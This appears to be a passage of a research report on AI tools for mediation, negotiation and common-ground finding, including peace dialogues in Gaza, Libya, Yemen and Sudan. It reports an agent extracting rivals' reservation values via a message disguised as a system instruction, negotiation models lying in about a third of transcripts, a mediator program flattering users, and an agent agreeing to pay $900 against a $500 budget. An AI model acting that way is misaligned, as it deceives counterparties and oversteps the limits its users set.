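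Fish and colleagues tried the method on abortion policy, a much more heated subject than most of DeepMind's. They drew up five statements from the opinions of 100 Americans and showed them to 100 others. Of these, 84 said that the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than well represented. People are far easier to please with a statement of their own camp's view than with a joint one, and the five statements describe the disagreement without resolving it. At the start of a conflict, though, an accurate description of the disagreement could be more useful to a mediator than a paragraph that everybody can live with.

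### Sending an AI to deliberate for you

Since 2024, researchers have put more effort into extending the method than into repeating the contest with human mediators. One extension replaces the human participants with AI representatives. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where each user has a representative that interviews them, keeps notes, and then joins discussions on its own, including ones the user doesn't know about. The representative writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements others propose. The site picks the winning statement by the Schulze method and recalculates the result whenever something changes. By May 2026, the site had hosted 140 deliberations with 159 representatives and 2,404 opinions.

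The representatives' opinions were rather alike. Opinions written from notes about the user had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical. The average was 0.649 when the representatives had first interviewed the user about the topic, though only 33 such opinions were available. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes about a user did not make the opinions more distinctive. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflected the language model's own leanings instead of the user's. Agreement among such representatives would be worth little, because it would come largely from the model they share.

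Users could correct anything said in their name, and the site emailed them weekly to encourage this, but only 8 of 91 had ever revised an opinion.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of writing the final statement. They wanted statements that representatives would recognise as their own and that a policymaker could act on. No method was best at both. The site's own method did best on recognition, but two AI judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9. One judge found that this specificity greatly reduced support, while the other found that it reduced support very little, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain. The trade-off arises because a sentence that names who must do what, and by when, gives somebody a reason to object. It also applies to peace agreements, which consist largely of such sentences.

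Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, ran into the same difficulty in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They had AI agents represent simulated people in 1,000 discussions about how to govern swarms of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible moment because everybody already agreed. The simulated people were satisfied with almost any sensible statement. To get disagreement, the researchers replaced the statements with a fixed budget for the agents to divide among four priorities, so that more for one meant less for another.

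When the agents had a budget to divide, their behavior began to affect the outcome. The researchers ran 5,947 of these discussions and measured how close the final budget came to what each simulated person had wanted. An agent had more influence if its instructions told it to write at greater length, be less cooperative, or state its demands in numbers. It also had more influence if it spoke later or ran on a particular company's model.

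They then tried the budget task with 746 real people. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, even though the other participants were all AI agents. Being represented by an agent came second, ahead of giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. In fairness ratings, representation closed 82 per cent of the gap between the single AI and taking part directly. For this study, the researchers had rewritten the agents' instructions to require honesty and forbid deception, a condition no negotiator can impose on the other side.

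## Can AI help parties with opposed interests strike a deal?

Users of the Habermas Machine give up nothing by approving one of its statements, but a negotiator who signs away a river gives up something valuable, and will do so only for something worth more. To help, an AI mediator must search the bargaining range between the two sides' reservation values, the worst terms each would accept. The search is mostly arithmetic, and it is harder to get both sides to report their reservation values honestly.

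### Trading across issues

When two parties negotiate only over price, one's gain is the other's loss. When they negotiate over several issues, both can gain by trading concessions if their priorities differ. Looking for such trades is called integrative bargaining. A mediator interviewed for *MedAIting with the Mediators* (Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues, 2026) explained it with a textbook parable about two people who want the same orange. One wants the pulp and the other wants the rind, so cutting the orange in half wastes half the pulp and half the rind.

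Suppose two states, A and B, are in dispute over territory, water and prisoners. Each state divides 100 points among the issues according to how much it values them, and both score 0 if they fail to reach a deal.

| Issue | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 60 | 20 |
| Water | 30 | 30 |
| Prisoners | 10 | 50 |

If A and B split every issue equally, each gets 50 points. They do better if A takes the territory and B takes the prisoners, which gives A 60 and B 50 with the water still to divide. Both value the water at 30, so the total will be 140 however they share it. The trade therefore creates 40 points of value, and how they divide the water determines how much of that each side claims.

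The Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash, picks the deal that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no deal. If A gets a share x of the water, the product is:

(60 + 30x) × (80 − 30x)

The two brackets always add up to 140, so their product is largest when they are equal, at x = 1/3. A gets the territory and a third of the water, B gets the prisoners and the rest of the water, and each ends up with 70 points.

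Multiplying the scores, unlike adding them, doesn't require anyone to decide whether a point means as much to A as to B. If A doubled all its numbers, every product would double and the same deal would still win. But the rule favours the party that needs a deal less. If having no deal were worth 20 points to A, perhaps because it has the stronger army, A would get two-thirds of the water and score 80 points to B's 60.

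Negotiators can compare the possible packages by hand when there are three issues, but twenty yes-or-no issues allow more than a million packages. The value of one issue may also depend on another, as when water is worth more to whoever holds the fields. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a software mediator for such cases. It asks each party for bids, or to choose between two packages, rather than for a complete list of values at the start. It uses the answers to look for a deal that nobody can improve for one side without hurting the other.

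### What A gains by lying

If A instead tells the mediator that its values are 45, 45 and 10, the same rule gives it the territory and five-sixths of the water. A then has 85 points by its true values, and B has 55. A would have received the territory anyway, because B cares little about it. But by understating how much it values the territory and overstating how much it values the water, A makes its share look less valuable than it is, so the formula gives it more water at B's expense.

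| What A reports (territory, water, prisoners) | What A receives | True value to A | True value to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 30, 10 (the truth) | Territory, a third of the water | 70 | 70 |
| 45, 45, 10 | Territory, five-sixths of the water | 85 | 55 |
| 20, 70, 10 | All the water, no territory | 30 | 70 |

In the last row, A lied too much, claiming to care so little about the territory that the formula gave it to B. To lie successfully, A needs a fair idea of B's priorities, so the side with better intelligence about the other can most easily abuse a mediator's formula.

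B can lie too, and both can exaggerate how well they would do without a deal. If each claims that walking away is worth 75 points, the mediator will find no bargaining range, because no package is worth more than 140 points in total. The parties would then lose a deal worth 70 to each of them.

### A limit on every mediator

It is natural to hope that a cleverer procedure would make honesty pay. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, in one basic case, no procedure can do this without giving up something else. Their theorem concerns a buyer and a seller of a single item. Each knows what the item is worth to them and knows only the odds of what it is worth to the other. The possible values overlap, so neither can be sure that a sale makes sense. Both care only about their average gain. Then no procedure can meet all of these conditions at once:

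- The sale goes through whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Neither party expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider puts in money.

The theorem applies to procedures with any number of rounds, even if the mediator never leaks a secret, because the problem comes from what the parties choose to tell the mediator.

Suppose that the baker and the tenant from the beginning of this report could each have any limit from $0 to $1,000, with equal likelihood. The best possible procedure then produces a deal only when the tenant's limit is at least $250 above the baker's. The tenant's is $500 above, so they would agree on the soundproofing. But the procedure would fail in seven of every sixteen cases in which a deal would have helped both. Those are the cases with the least to gain, so the procedure would still capture about 84 per cent of the possible benefit.

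A mediator can sometimes avoid the theorem's result by changing the conditions it assumes. If everybody knows that the baker will accept $400 and that the tenant can pay $600, the mediator can propose $500 every time and nobody gains by lying. A donor can also add money, or an inspector can check what the parties say. Checking helps more than secrecy because confidential computing, which hides data even from whoever runs the machine, can protect a false number as well as a true one. The theorem matters for peace because private information is also a standard explanation for war.

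### Preparing one party at a time

Mediators often prepare for a joint session by meeting each party alone, to learn what they want and get them thinking about the other side. But *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent did no substantive preparation in civil cases and 61 per cent did none in family cases. Bergen and Kraus built a program to do this preparation and tested it on people.

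The program has four modules, all running OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first reads the user's messages and estimates 11 things about the user, such as which issues they care about most and how cooperative they feel. The second uses those estimates to hold the conversation, which starts with building rapport, moves on to priorities and trade-offs, and ends with the other side's point of view. The third, a critic, reviews each reply before the user sees it and can send it back for rewriting. After the conversation, the fourth writes a report for a human mediator.

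Bergen and Kraus recruited 38 students and asked each to play one of three roommates in a dispute about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty prepared with the program and 18 with professional mediators, in conversations of eight to ten minutes. The other two roommates were fictional. Their preferences left room for trades, but the program had no information about those preferences.

On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 among the program's users and from 3.09 to 3.73 among the professionals' clients. Both groups also became more confident in an outcome that would suit everybody. Only the program's users felt significantly better able to stand by their principles and handle frustration, and only the professionals' clients felt significantly more confident about negotiating. Understanding the other side is a large part of the purpose of preparation, but neither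 group felt readier to do it.

The program estimated what the students wanted more accurately than the professionals did. Its typical error was 0.61, against 0.95 for the humans, or 36 per cent lower. This is encouraging for the use of software to find trades, since a search like the one for A and B depends on accurate estimates of what each side values. But a government would have reason to mislead the program, and the students had none.

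The program also flattered people. Affirming content appeared in 36.6 per cent of its messages, against 18.9 per cent of the professionals', and students often remarked that it was too positive. After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, by an average of 0.20 points, while those who had talked to a professional rated them as less important, by 0.36 points. Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign of entrenchment, which would matter because, as the worked example shows, a party that has come to care more about everything has less to trade. The groups were too small for this to be more than tentative evidence, and the experiment can't show that the flattery caused the change.

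The critic had rejected only 2.6 per cent of messages, because each compliment was harmless on its own. For a second study, with 22 students, Bergen and Kraus told the program to challenge vague answers, ask how a roommate might see things differently, and ask what the student would do if the plan failed. They also made the critic stricter, and it intervened in 22.2 per cent of messages. Affirmation fell to 16.8 per cent, slightly below the professionals' rate. Students' confidence about negotiating rose significantly, but the gain in trust, from 3.00 to 3.41, was no longer statistically significant. People may trust a mediator less when it stops agreeing with them, or the sample may have been too small to tell. The second study's results include no new importance ratings, so it is unclear whether reducing the flattery also reduced the entrenchment.

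No negotiation followed in either study, so although students reported how prepared they felt, we don't know whether they would have reached a better deal. The program was also instructed not to mention AI when it introduced itself, though it had to say it was an AI if asked. The trust ratings may therefore be a poor guide to how people would react to a mediator they knew from the start was an AI.

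### An AI in the middle of a quarrel

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested an AI mediator in live disputes. Each of the 164 participants played an online seller whose customer, always played by an AI system, claimed to have received the wrong basketball jersey. The customer wanted a refund, the seller refused, and each had posted a nasty review of the other. Before the talks, sellers divided 100 points among the refund, the two reviews and the apologies, and they could earn up to $3 extra for getting what they had said they valued. Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator from an online work platform, and some had no mediator.

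Talks broke down in 47.3 per cent of disputes with the AI mediator, 58.0 per cent with the human mediator and 54.2 per cent with no mediator. Chance could easily produce differences of that size in a sample this small, so the experiment does not show that an AI mediator brings about more deals. Talks often failed even though a seller got no bonus if either side walked away. In one dispute, a human mediator got both parties to accept a full refund in return for the jersey, but the talks then collapsed over an apology.

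The AI mediator did change the conversation. Sellers expressed less negative emotion after its messages than before them, while the human mediators had no significant effect. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. Human mediators typically told the parties that they would both have to compromise, while the AI proposed specific packages, such as a brief apology in exchange for a corrected review and 20 per cent store credit. When the two sides' priorities differed most, and there was most to gain from trading, disputes with the AI mediator tended to end with more points in total than those with a human, though the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

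The experiment was easier for the mediators than real life in two ways. They could see both sides' points, so they never faced the problem of A's false report, and they were competing with amateurs, as the Habermas Machine was. No mediator can avoid the further problem that parties may not have settled priorities. When Hale and Gratch asked sellers for their priorities again after the dispute, the new answers correlated only moderately with the old ones (0.58, where 1 means the same order). The sellers seem to have been working out their values as they went along, whereas the Nash formula treats a party's values as fixed.

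Other researchers have tested AI mediators on simulated disputants. In *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025), Li, Alnaibari and colleagues inserted mediating messages into hostile Reddit threads and had a language model predict how the users would reply. The simulated users became less abusive but hardly less argumentative. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025), AI agents played the parties to legal disputes. When the researchers let stubbornly competitive agents reconsider their strategy after each turn, the success rate rose from 18 to 44 per cent. Both studies tested only AI agents, and real litigants may be much more stubborn.

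### What professional mediators want

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals who work in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, mostly on workplace, family, business and small-claims disputes. Sixteen were interested in AI as a co-mediator that would support a session without taking it over. They wanted it to take notes, suggest questions, and list the interests behind each issue. Eight wanted help drafting agreements, which one said could take up to seven hours in a complicated case.

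Many also wanted help with reality testing, which means getting a party to face what will happen if the talks fail. A divorce mediator explained that people often overestimate how well they would do in another process, and that a neutral mediator can't tell them so. An AI system could give them a probability of doing well there. This would correct a party's inflated idea of its reservation value, which can open up a bargaining range where there seemed to be none.

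A suggested settlement is riskier. One mediator had seen an AI system propose a figure that anchored the negotiation and stalled it. The same could happen with the baker and the tenant. If software proposes $650 as a fair amount, whichever of them was hoping for less has a new reason to hold out.

The researchers then sketched some tools that don't yet exist and considered how they might fail. One was a screen that would show the bargaining range during a session and update as the parties spoke. They realised that a lawyer acting in bad faith could shrink the displayed range just by making an extreme demand, which would look as legitimate as everyone else's. The mediator could remove the demand only by openly taking sides.

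Several of the professionals measured success by whether two colleagues could go back to work and be civil to each other, rather than by whether they reached a deal. By that standard, the AI mediator that calmed angry sellers without producing significantly more settlements might look more successful than it does when judged by impasse rates.

### Agents that bargain for their owners

Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). These agents represent one side rather than mediate, but studies of them are still relevant to mediation because they show how well software handles concessions, secrets and bluffs.

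The largest study is a competition run by MIT researchers and described in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025). Entrants wrote instructions for a negotiating agent, and every agent bargained with every other over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The researchers' first account covers 253 entrants and about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan puts the final number of negotiations at more than 180,000. All the agents in the first account ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model, so those results compare different instructions given to the same model.

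In a competition where AI agents negotiated with one another, agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals but claimed less of the value in them, while dominant agents claimed more. An agent called "The Art of the Deal", instructed to be ruthless, did badly because other agents kept walking away from it. The overall winner prepared systematically before each negotiation, working out its aims and its walk-away point. These results largely match textbook advice for human negotiators. In a separate part of the competition, 259 people held 1,550 negotiations with the agents, and their ratings of the experience agreed moderately well with those given by AI counterparts. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions that warmth may matter less when one side has such poor alternatives that it will stay at the table anyway (Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*).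 That caveat is relevant to wars between unequal powers.

One entrant's agent tricked some opposing agents into revealing their reservation values by sending them a message disguised as a system instruction. The message asked for three offers, from the opening one to the best and final, and promised that the sender would not see the answer. The trick made the agent one of the best at claiming value. Few human negotiators would fall for it. An AI mediator that held both sides' reservation values would be an even more attractive target than one party's agent.

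*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with students at the end of an MBA negotiation course. When negotiating a job offer with several issues, 23 pairs of students achieved 87.4 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain on average, while two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96.0 per cent. Some other models did worse than the students until they were prompted to track the other side's likely preferences and plan each round. GPT-5 also matched or beat the students when it bargained against them directly, in 89 sessions about a property price and 55 about a job. These results suggest that an earlier comparison, *LLM Rationalis?*, is out of date. It found that four models stuck to extreme positions whatever the context, and that more capable models negotiated no better.

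A model that bargains well may still be unfit to mediate, because neither side could use a mediator that bluffs, even if a client may accept bluffing from an advocate. Zhu and colleagues also had a judge look for deception in the transcripts. The lie rate was about 40 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, 34 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 32 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though it was much lower for xAI's models.

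In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees, who did not approve the terms before each sale. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, Anthropic randomly gave some people a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. The people with the weaker model did not notice the disadvantage and rated their deals as just as fair. Of the 28 people represented by each model in different runs, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

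A government with a second-rate agent might likewise sign poor terms and think it had been well served. It might also find that the agent had ignored its limits. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when its user had hoped to spend $500.

Each side in a negotiation can try to gain an advantage by getting a better AI agent. Madmon and Tennenholtz argue in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that mediation should begin earlier, when the parties are choosing their agents. In their invented example, two firms each choose between a strong model and a cheap one, and the second firm can add a tool that improves its bargaining position. Without mediation, both choose the cheap model, the second firm adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. Both would do better with strong models and no tool.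 If a platform only bans the tool, the total payoff rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second firm's payoff falls to 3.85, so it would have to be forced or paid to accept the ban.

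## What has AI common-ground finding achieved in live armed conflicts?

The experiments described so far tested AI mediators on people with little to lose. Since 2020, the United Nations and several peace organisations have used related software during or close to wars, including those in Yemen, Libya, Sudan and Gaza. The software has helped people on opposing sides find statements they could all endorse, and helped mediators hear from civilians they could not easily meet. But in their published accounts, the people who ran these projects do not credit the software with a ceasefire, a clause in an agreement or a negotiator's decision.

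Most of the projects were collective dialogues, in which many people answer open questions online and vote on one another's answers. The UN uses Remesh, a commercial platform that can host about 1,000 people at once. Polis is an open-source alternative. According to CMI's *“Digital peacemaking” terminology* (2026), Polis users submit short statements and vote on one another's, and the software groups people who vote alike and highlights statements with support across the groups. CMI, a Finnish peace foundation, has run several such projects.

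### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

The most fully documented case took place between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza that followed the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe working with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, to look for statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could endorse. They think it may be the first use of language models to bridge divides during a high-stakes conflict. The participants were private citizens, so this was Track 2 diplomacy.

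The organisers treated Palestinian citizens of Israel as a third side, because they may not fully identify with either Israelis or Palestinians and a two-sided design could have marginalised them. Each side first held its own dialogue, because few people would have trusted a joint one at the start. The first side had to take part without any sign of goodwill from the others, and the organisers chose Israeli Jews for this because of the imbalance of power between the sides. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza went second, and Palestinian citizens of Israel third. About 100 people took part in these three dialogues.

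Each group listed its red lines, the acts it would not commit and the acts it would not accept from the other side. The lists matched better than many had expected. Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and the Israelis had already ruled out talk of deporting Palestinians. Other matches were looser. The Palestinians also objected to anyone who supported the war and regarded the Israeli army as moral. The closest Israeli red line was harming Palestinian civilians, but an Israeli could sincerely respect that line and still support the war and regard the army as moral.

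One of the most useful results, a distinction between justifying and explaining the 7 October attack, came from discussion among people. The Israeli group had named justifying the attack as a red line. When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed the list, some feared that this would forbid anyone to discuss why the attack had happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant saying what caused it, which was allowed. Participants later used the distinction to discuss other painful subjects.

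### How the software chose statements

In each of the four cycles, participants joined a video call, then moved to Remesh, where they answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. Nobody could vote on every answer, so the software predicted the missing votes from the ones cast. It then searched for bridging statements, which are answers that people on every side support.

The simpler of its two methods is max-min agreement. If a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s, then:

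Score of s = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all the groups

Suppose that 70 northerners and 30 southerners in a divided country vote on three statements:

| Statement | North agrees | South agrees | Total | Max-min score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The southern militia must disarm before talks | 63 (90%) | 9 (30%) | 72 | 30% |
| Both sides must let ambulances through checkpoints | 49 (70%) | 21 (70%) | 70 | 70% |
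| Northern troops must withdraw before talks | 14 (20%) | 27 (90%) | 41 | 20% |

The demand for the militia to disarm has the most supporters only because there are more northerners. Under max-min agreement, the statement about ambulances wins easily. The result would be the same if the north had sent 700 people, since only the percentage of support within each group counts.

The other method comes from Community Notes, the feature on the social network X that lets users add corrections to misleading posts. It does not need to know who belongs to which side, because it works this out from the votes. Counting agreement as 1 and disagreement as −1, it looks for the numbers that best fit this formula:

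Predicted vote of person p on statement s = μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ × fₛ

Here μ is how readily people agree in general, and iₚ is how readily this person does. fₚ and fₛ are the positions of the person and the statement relative to the main line of division. If both are on the same side, the product fₚfₛ is positive and the person will probably agree. The term iₛ is the statement's remaining appeal after accounting for the division.

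In the example, we assume that μ and every iₚ are zero, and place northerners at +1 and southerners at −1. The average vote on disarming the militia is 0.8 in the north and −0.4 in the south. The best fit is iₛ = 0.2, the midpoint of the two averages, and fₛ = 0.6, half the gap between them. The ambulance statement averages 0.4 on both sides, so its iₛ is 0.4 and its fₛ is zero. It has more appeal across the divide than the militia statement and no slant towards either side. Konya and colleagues favoured statements with a high iₛ and an fₛ near zero.

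They advanced a statement if it did well enough by either method, because max-min agreement alone would have given every group a veto. They had also divided participants by characteristics such as age, gender and religiosity. If the software predicted, perhaps wrongly, that only a quarter of older southerners would support the ambulance statement, its max-min score would fall from 70 to 25 per cent.

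### From raw answers to a vote

Many of the selected answers repeated one another, ran several ideas together or were badly worded. OpenAI's GPT-4 models extracted the distinct ideas and wrote a clear version of each, keeping the participants' own words where possible. Konya and colleagues estimate that this step took a few hours, while drafting by committee on such sensitive subjects can take months. The time saved made it practical to run four cycles in four months.

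Using AI also gave a machine influence over the wording of statements, in a conflict where wording is disputed. This is a reason for caution, because a model's answers can vary with the language of the question. *Leveraging AI in peace processes* (Wählisch and Kufus, 2025) cites research in which GPT-3.5, an older model, reported 34 per cent fewer casualties on average when asked about Israeli airstrikes in Hebrew than in Arabic. Konya and colleagues tested several versions of their instructions on native speakers, who did not know which version had produced which text. The speakers always preferred the output when the instructions and examples were in their own language. Reviewers from the different sides then checked the questions, draft statements and results. But during the live joint session, Google Translate turned each answer into Hebrew, Arabic and English, and people voted on those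 translations before anyone had reviewed them.

The final vote used no AI. Every participant rated and ranked every statement, and the organisers calculated the results with formulas that gave each side equal weight regardless of how many participants it had. Participants could reject a statement if the model had distorted what they meant, but they could not restore a good idea that the software had discarded earlier.

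### What the peacebuilders agreed

About 120 people took part in the joint cycle. They produced five demands to world leaders and five messages to residents of the region, shortened here:

| Addressed to | Statement | Lowest agreement on any side |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Include civil society in peace discussions | 94% |
| Leaders | Create an international fund for a long-term solution | 93% |
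| Leaders | Form a global coalition to help rebuild Gaza | 93% |
| Leaders | Immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages | 92% |
| Leaders | Recognise both sides' trauma | 90% |
| Residents | Recognise both peoples' right to self-determination | 96% |
| Residents | Condemn violence and promote human dignity | 93% |
| Residents | Press governments to end hostilities and negotiate | 92% |
| Residents | Build a regional coalition against violence and extremism | 92% |
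| Residents | Demand an end to the occupation and to settlement expansion | 84% |

People often agree to things they don't much care about, so the rankings add information that the percentages who agreed don't show. A statement earned one point for each first place, half a point for each second, a third for each third, and so on, averaged within each side and then across the sides. The ceasefire demand scored 0.88, which means that between 76 and 85 per cent of people put it first. No other demand scored more than 0.33. Among the messages to residents, the one about the occupation had the least agreement but scored 0.47, just below the highest score of 0.50. The coalition against extremism scored only 0.20, although at least 92 per cent of every side accepted it.

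The Alliance put the five demands into a joint letter for its briefings and advocacy. Konya and colleagues do not report that any government or negotiator acted on the letter. The project was designed mainly to repair relations among peacebuilders, and getting unofficial agreements to governments is a separate problem.

On that narrower aim, it seems to have done well. According to Konya and colleagues, many people doubted at the start that a constructive joint dialogue was possible. But the participants had chosen to take part and already worked for peace, so we can infer little from their agreement about the Israeli and Palestinian publics, and less about the people directing the war. There was also no control group, and with patient facilitators and three preparatory rounds, the same people might have reached much the same ten statements without AI. Konya and colleagues call their work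 a case study rather than research and say that it can't support strong causal claims.

Outsiders can't check much of it either, because the organisers published only selected results, and no figures for individual sides, to prevent misuse. Readers therefore can't tell who was reluctant about the occupation message. Konya works for Remesh, and another of the researchers works for the Alliance.

### The pull towards vague statements

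A world leader would have to do very little to "recognise both sides' trauma". Konya and colleagues warn that methods based only on agreement may favour bland or abstract statements, which could leave negotiators with nothing concrete enough for a peace deal.

Neither formula accounts for what a statement would commit people to. Suppose that 95 per cent of both northerners and southerners agree that the two sides should share a river fairly, while 60 per cent of northerners and 55 per cent of southerners agree that the south should get 40 per cent of the water. Max-min agreement scores the first statement at 95 and the second at 55, although the second is far more valuable to a mediator because a majority on each side has accepted an actual division of the water. Low and colleagues found the same trade-off between agreement and commitment on the HABERMOLT website.

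In an essay in ICIP's *Peace in the Digital Age* (2025), Luke Thorburn, who worked on the Israeli-Palestinian project, compares the effect to a familiar diplomatic move. When negotiators can't agree on how to distribute something, they may agree that the distribution should be "fair", or on a procedure for discussing it later. This can keep talks going, but somebody must eventually settle the disagreement. Thorburn sees some of this vagueness in the values and visions from the project's early cycles. For example, the organisers identified prosperity as a vision that all three groups shared. The Israeli Jews had written about growth for everyone in the region and respect for the climate, while the Palestinian citizens of Israel had asked for better jobs. Konya and colleagues do caution that such labels capture only a common thread.

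Thorburn is working on a way to find statements that are both bridging and unambiguous. The method might combine a score for agreement with one for specificity. This would help a mediator notice the 40 per cent proposal, though it wouldn't make anyone more willing to accept it.

Sometimes people share little common ground. Community Notes publishes a note only if its formula predicts that people across the political spectrum will find it helpful, and fewer than 10 per cent of notes pass. Thorburn expects better results where organisers have built trust first and participants know they must keep living beside one another.

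### The UN's dialogues in Yemen and Libya

The UN had used Remesh for about four years when the Israeli-Palestinian project began. Konya and colleagues count more than 60 UN dialogues, and CMI's *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026) reports more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan and Guatemala.

Wählisch and Kufus, who have both worked on such dialogues, date the first to 2020, when the office of the UN envoy for Yemen asked hundreds of civil society representatives for their views on a nationwide ceasefire, the political process and humanitarian needs. Participants answered anonymously, and Remesh grouped their answers, collected votes on them and showed where people agreed. Wählisch and Kufus write that this informed the UN's mediation strategies but give no example of a proposal that changed as a result.

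For Libya, there is a better record of who received the results. In 2020, the UN mission held a digital dialogue with over 1,000 young people about security, the economy and politics, according to The Global Observatory's *Adapting Peacemaking to Conflict in the Digital Age* (2025). Konya and colleagues report that Stephanie Williams, who led the UN's mediation there, ran dialogues during the ceasefire negotiations. Wählisch and Kufus add that she took the findings to the negotiating parties and briefed the Security Council on them. The UN also published the results of later dialogues, partly to put pressure on the formal talks.

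In an interview for ICIP, Williams recalled five sessions over five months, mostly with young people. She said the vast majority wanted elections, a change in the status quo, and more openness about oil revenue. This helped her team rebut a widespread claim that only the Muslim Brotherhood wanted elections. Such a consultation is useful because a mediator who can show what the public wants is harder to mislead. Williams mediated the ceasefire of October 2020, but she did not credit the dialogues with any of its terms.

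Williams described a digital measure that directly affected the talks, though it did not involve finding common ground. When political negotiations began in November 2020, fake Facebook pages appeared, meant to shame and frighten the 17 women taking part. The UN reported the pages, and Facebook removed them within 24 hours. Williams said this kept the women in the talks, although one later withdrew.

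### Three attempts in Sudan

War broke out in Sudan in April 2023 between the army and the Rapid Support Forces, a paramilitary group. Organisers have since tried to give civilians a voice in ending it, but have had particular trouble reaching people still in the country.

CMI ran two dialogues on Remesh in July 2023, one for women's groups and one for young people and the Resistance Committees, which are grassroots pro-democracy groups. Each began with a live session in Arabic and then stayed open for a week. CMI's *Artificial intelligence and peacemaking* reports that 72 per cent of participants in the women's dialogue were outside Sudan, 40 per cent were over 55, and none were under 25. Remesh needs only a basic 2G mobile connection, but several people still struggled to connect.

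In the women's dialogue, 70 per cent of participants endorsed two specific proposals, a 40 per cent quota for women in all delegations and parties and a commission to review the language of every document in the political process. They were answering a multiple-choice question, so the organisers had supplied the details. This may be one practical way to avoid vagueness, although it gives whoever writes the options a good deal of power. The Resistance Committees suggested that the Emergency Rooms, local groups delivering aid, could monitor a possible ceasefire. CMI sent the findings to the participants and to what it calls key international actors, and used them in its own work. It does not report that either armed force saw or responded to them, and it notes that a link to the official peace process would have made the dialogues' purpose clearer.

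A broader effort involved Tagadom, a coalition of Sudanese parties, armed movements, professional bodies and civil society groups. More than 600 people attended its founding conference in Addis Ababa in May 2024, most of them from outside Sudan, Darfur24 reported. Authorities in army-held cities stopped dozens of others from travelling. In principle, online consultation should be most useful in these conditions, because people can take part without travelling. The peacebuilding organisation Build Up gave the conference operational and technical support, according to its *Inclusive Politics*. *Inclusive Politics* also notes that Build Up uses AI in its digital dialogues to interpret responses and help find bridging positions, but it doesn't specify what AI did for Tagadom or whether it altered any text.

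Before the conference, the Sudanese researcher Nada Wanni (2024) observed in *Sudanese Dialogue and Political Processes at a Time of War* that its Western supporters were speaking of "digital inclusion", but that it was unclear how people in the conflict zones would benefit. The coalition was already choosing its invitees. Wanni complained more broadly that Sudanese elites had long used lists of women, young people and civil society groups to make a controlled process look open. Her argument applies to any consultation whose organisers decide in private what to do with the answers, although she was not writing about AI.

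The largest recent consultation used Mersal, a WhatsApp chatbot for Sudanese people at home and abroad. Build Up's *Mersal Consultation Report* (2026) covers a round held between 25 March and 10 April 2026, before an international ministerial meeting on Sudan in Berlin. Earlier rounds took place in August and October 2025. The organisers worked with the offices of the UN and EU envoys and asked participants what the ministers should hear. Through the chatbot and Polis, 1,640 people submitted 863 statements and cast more than 61,000 votes. Polis then grouped participants by how they voted and separated shared priorities from divisive ones.

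This time, 44 per cent of participants were inside Sudan. But the data were sparse. The average participant voted on about 37 of the 863 statements (roughly 4 per cent), and the average statement received about 71 votes. Build Up says the results are not statistically representative of the Sudanese population and should be read as an indication of where people agree and differ. In its report, Build Up names the intended audience but does not say what the ministers did with the findings.

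### What the evidence can support

The newest projects have made it easier to take part. In Yemen in 2024 and 2025, CMI invited young members of political parties and movements to send text or voice messages in their own dialect over WhatsApp. OpenAI's software transcribed and translated the messages, and an open-source tool called Talk to the City grouped them by theme. The results were meant for discussions of Yemen's political future. CMI has also consulted Armenians and Azerbaijanis before they met in person, so that the mediators would know which ideas had the most support. This modest use of AI is probably a good one, since it saves mediators time and leaves the talks to people.

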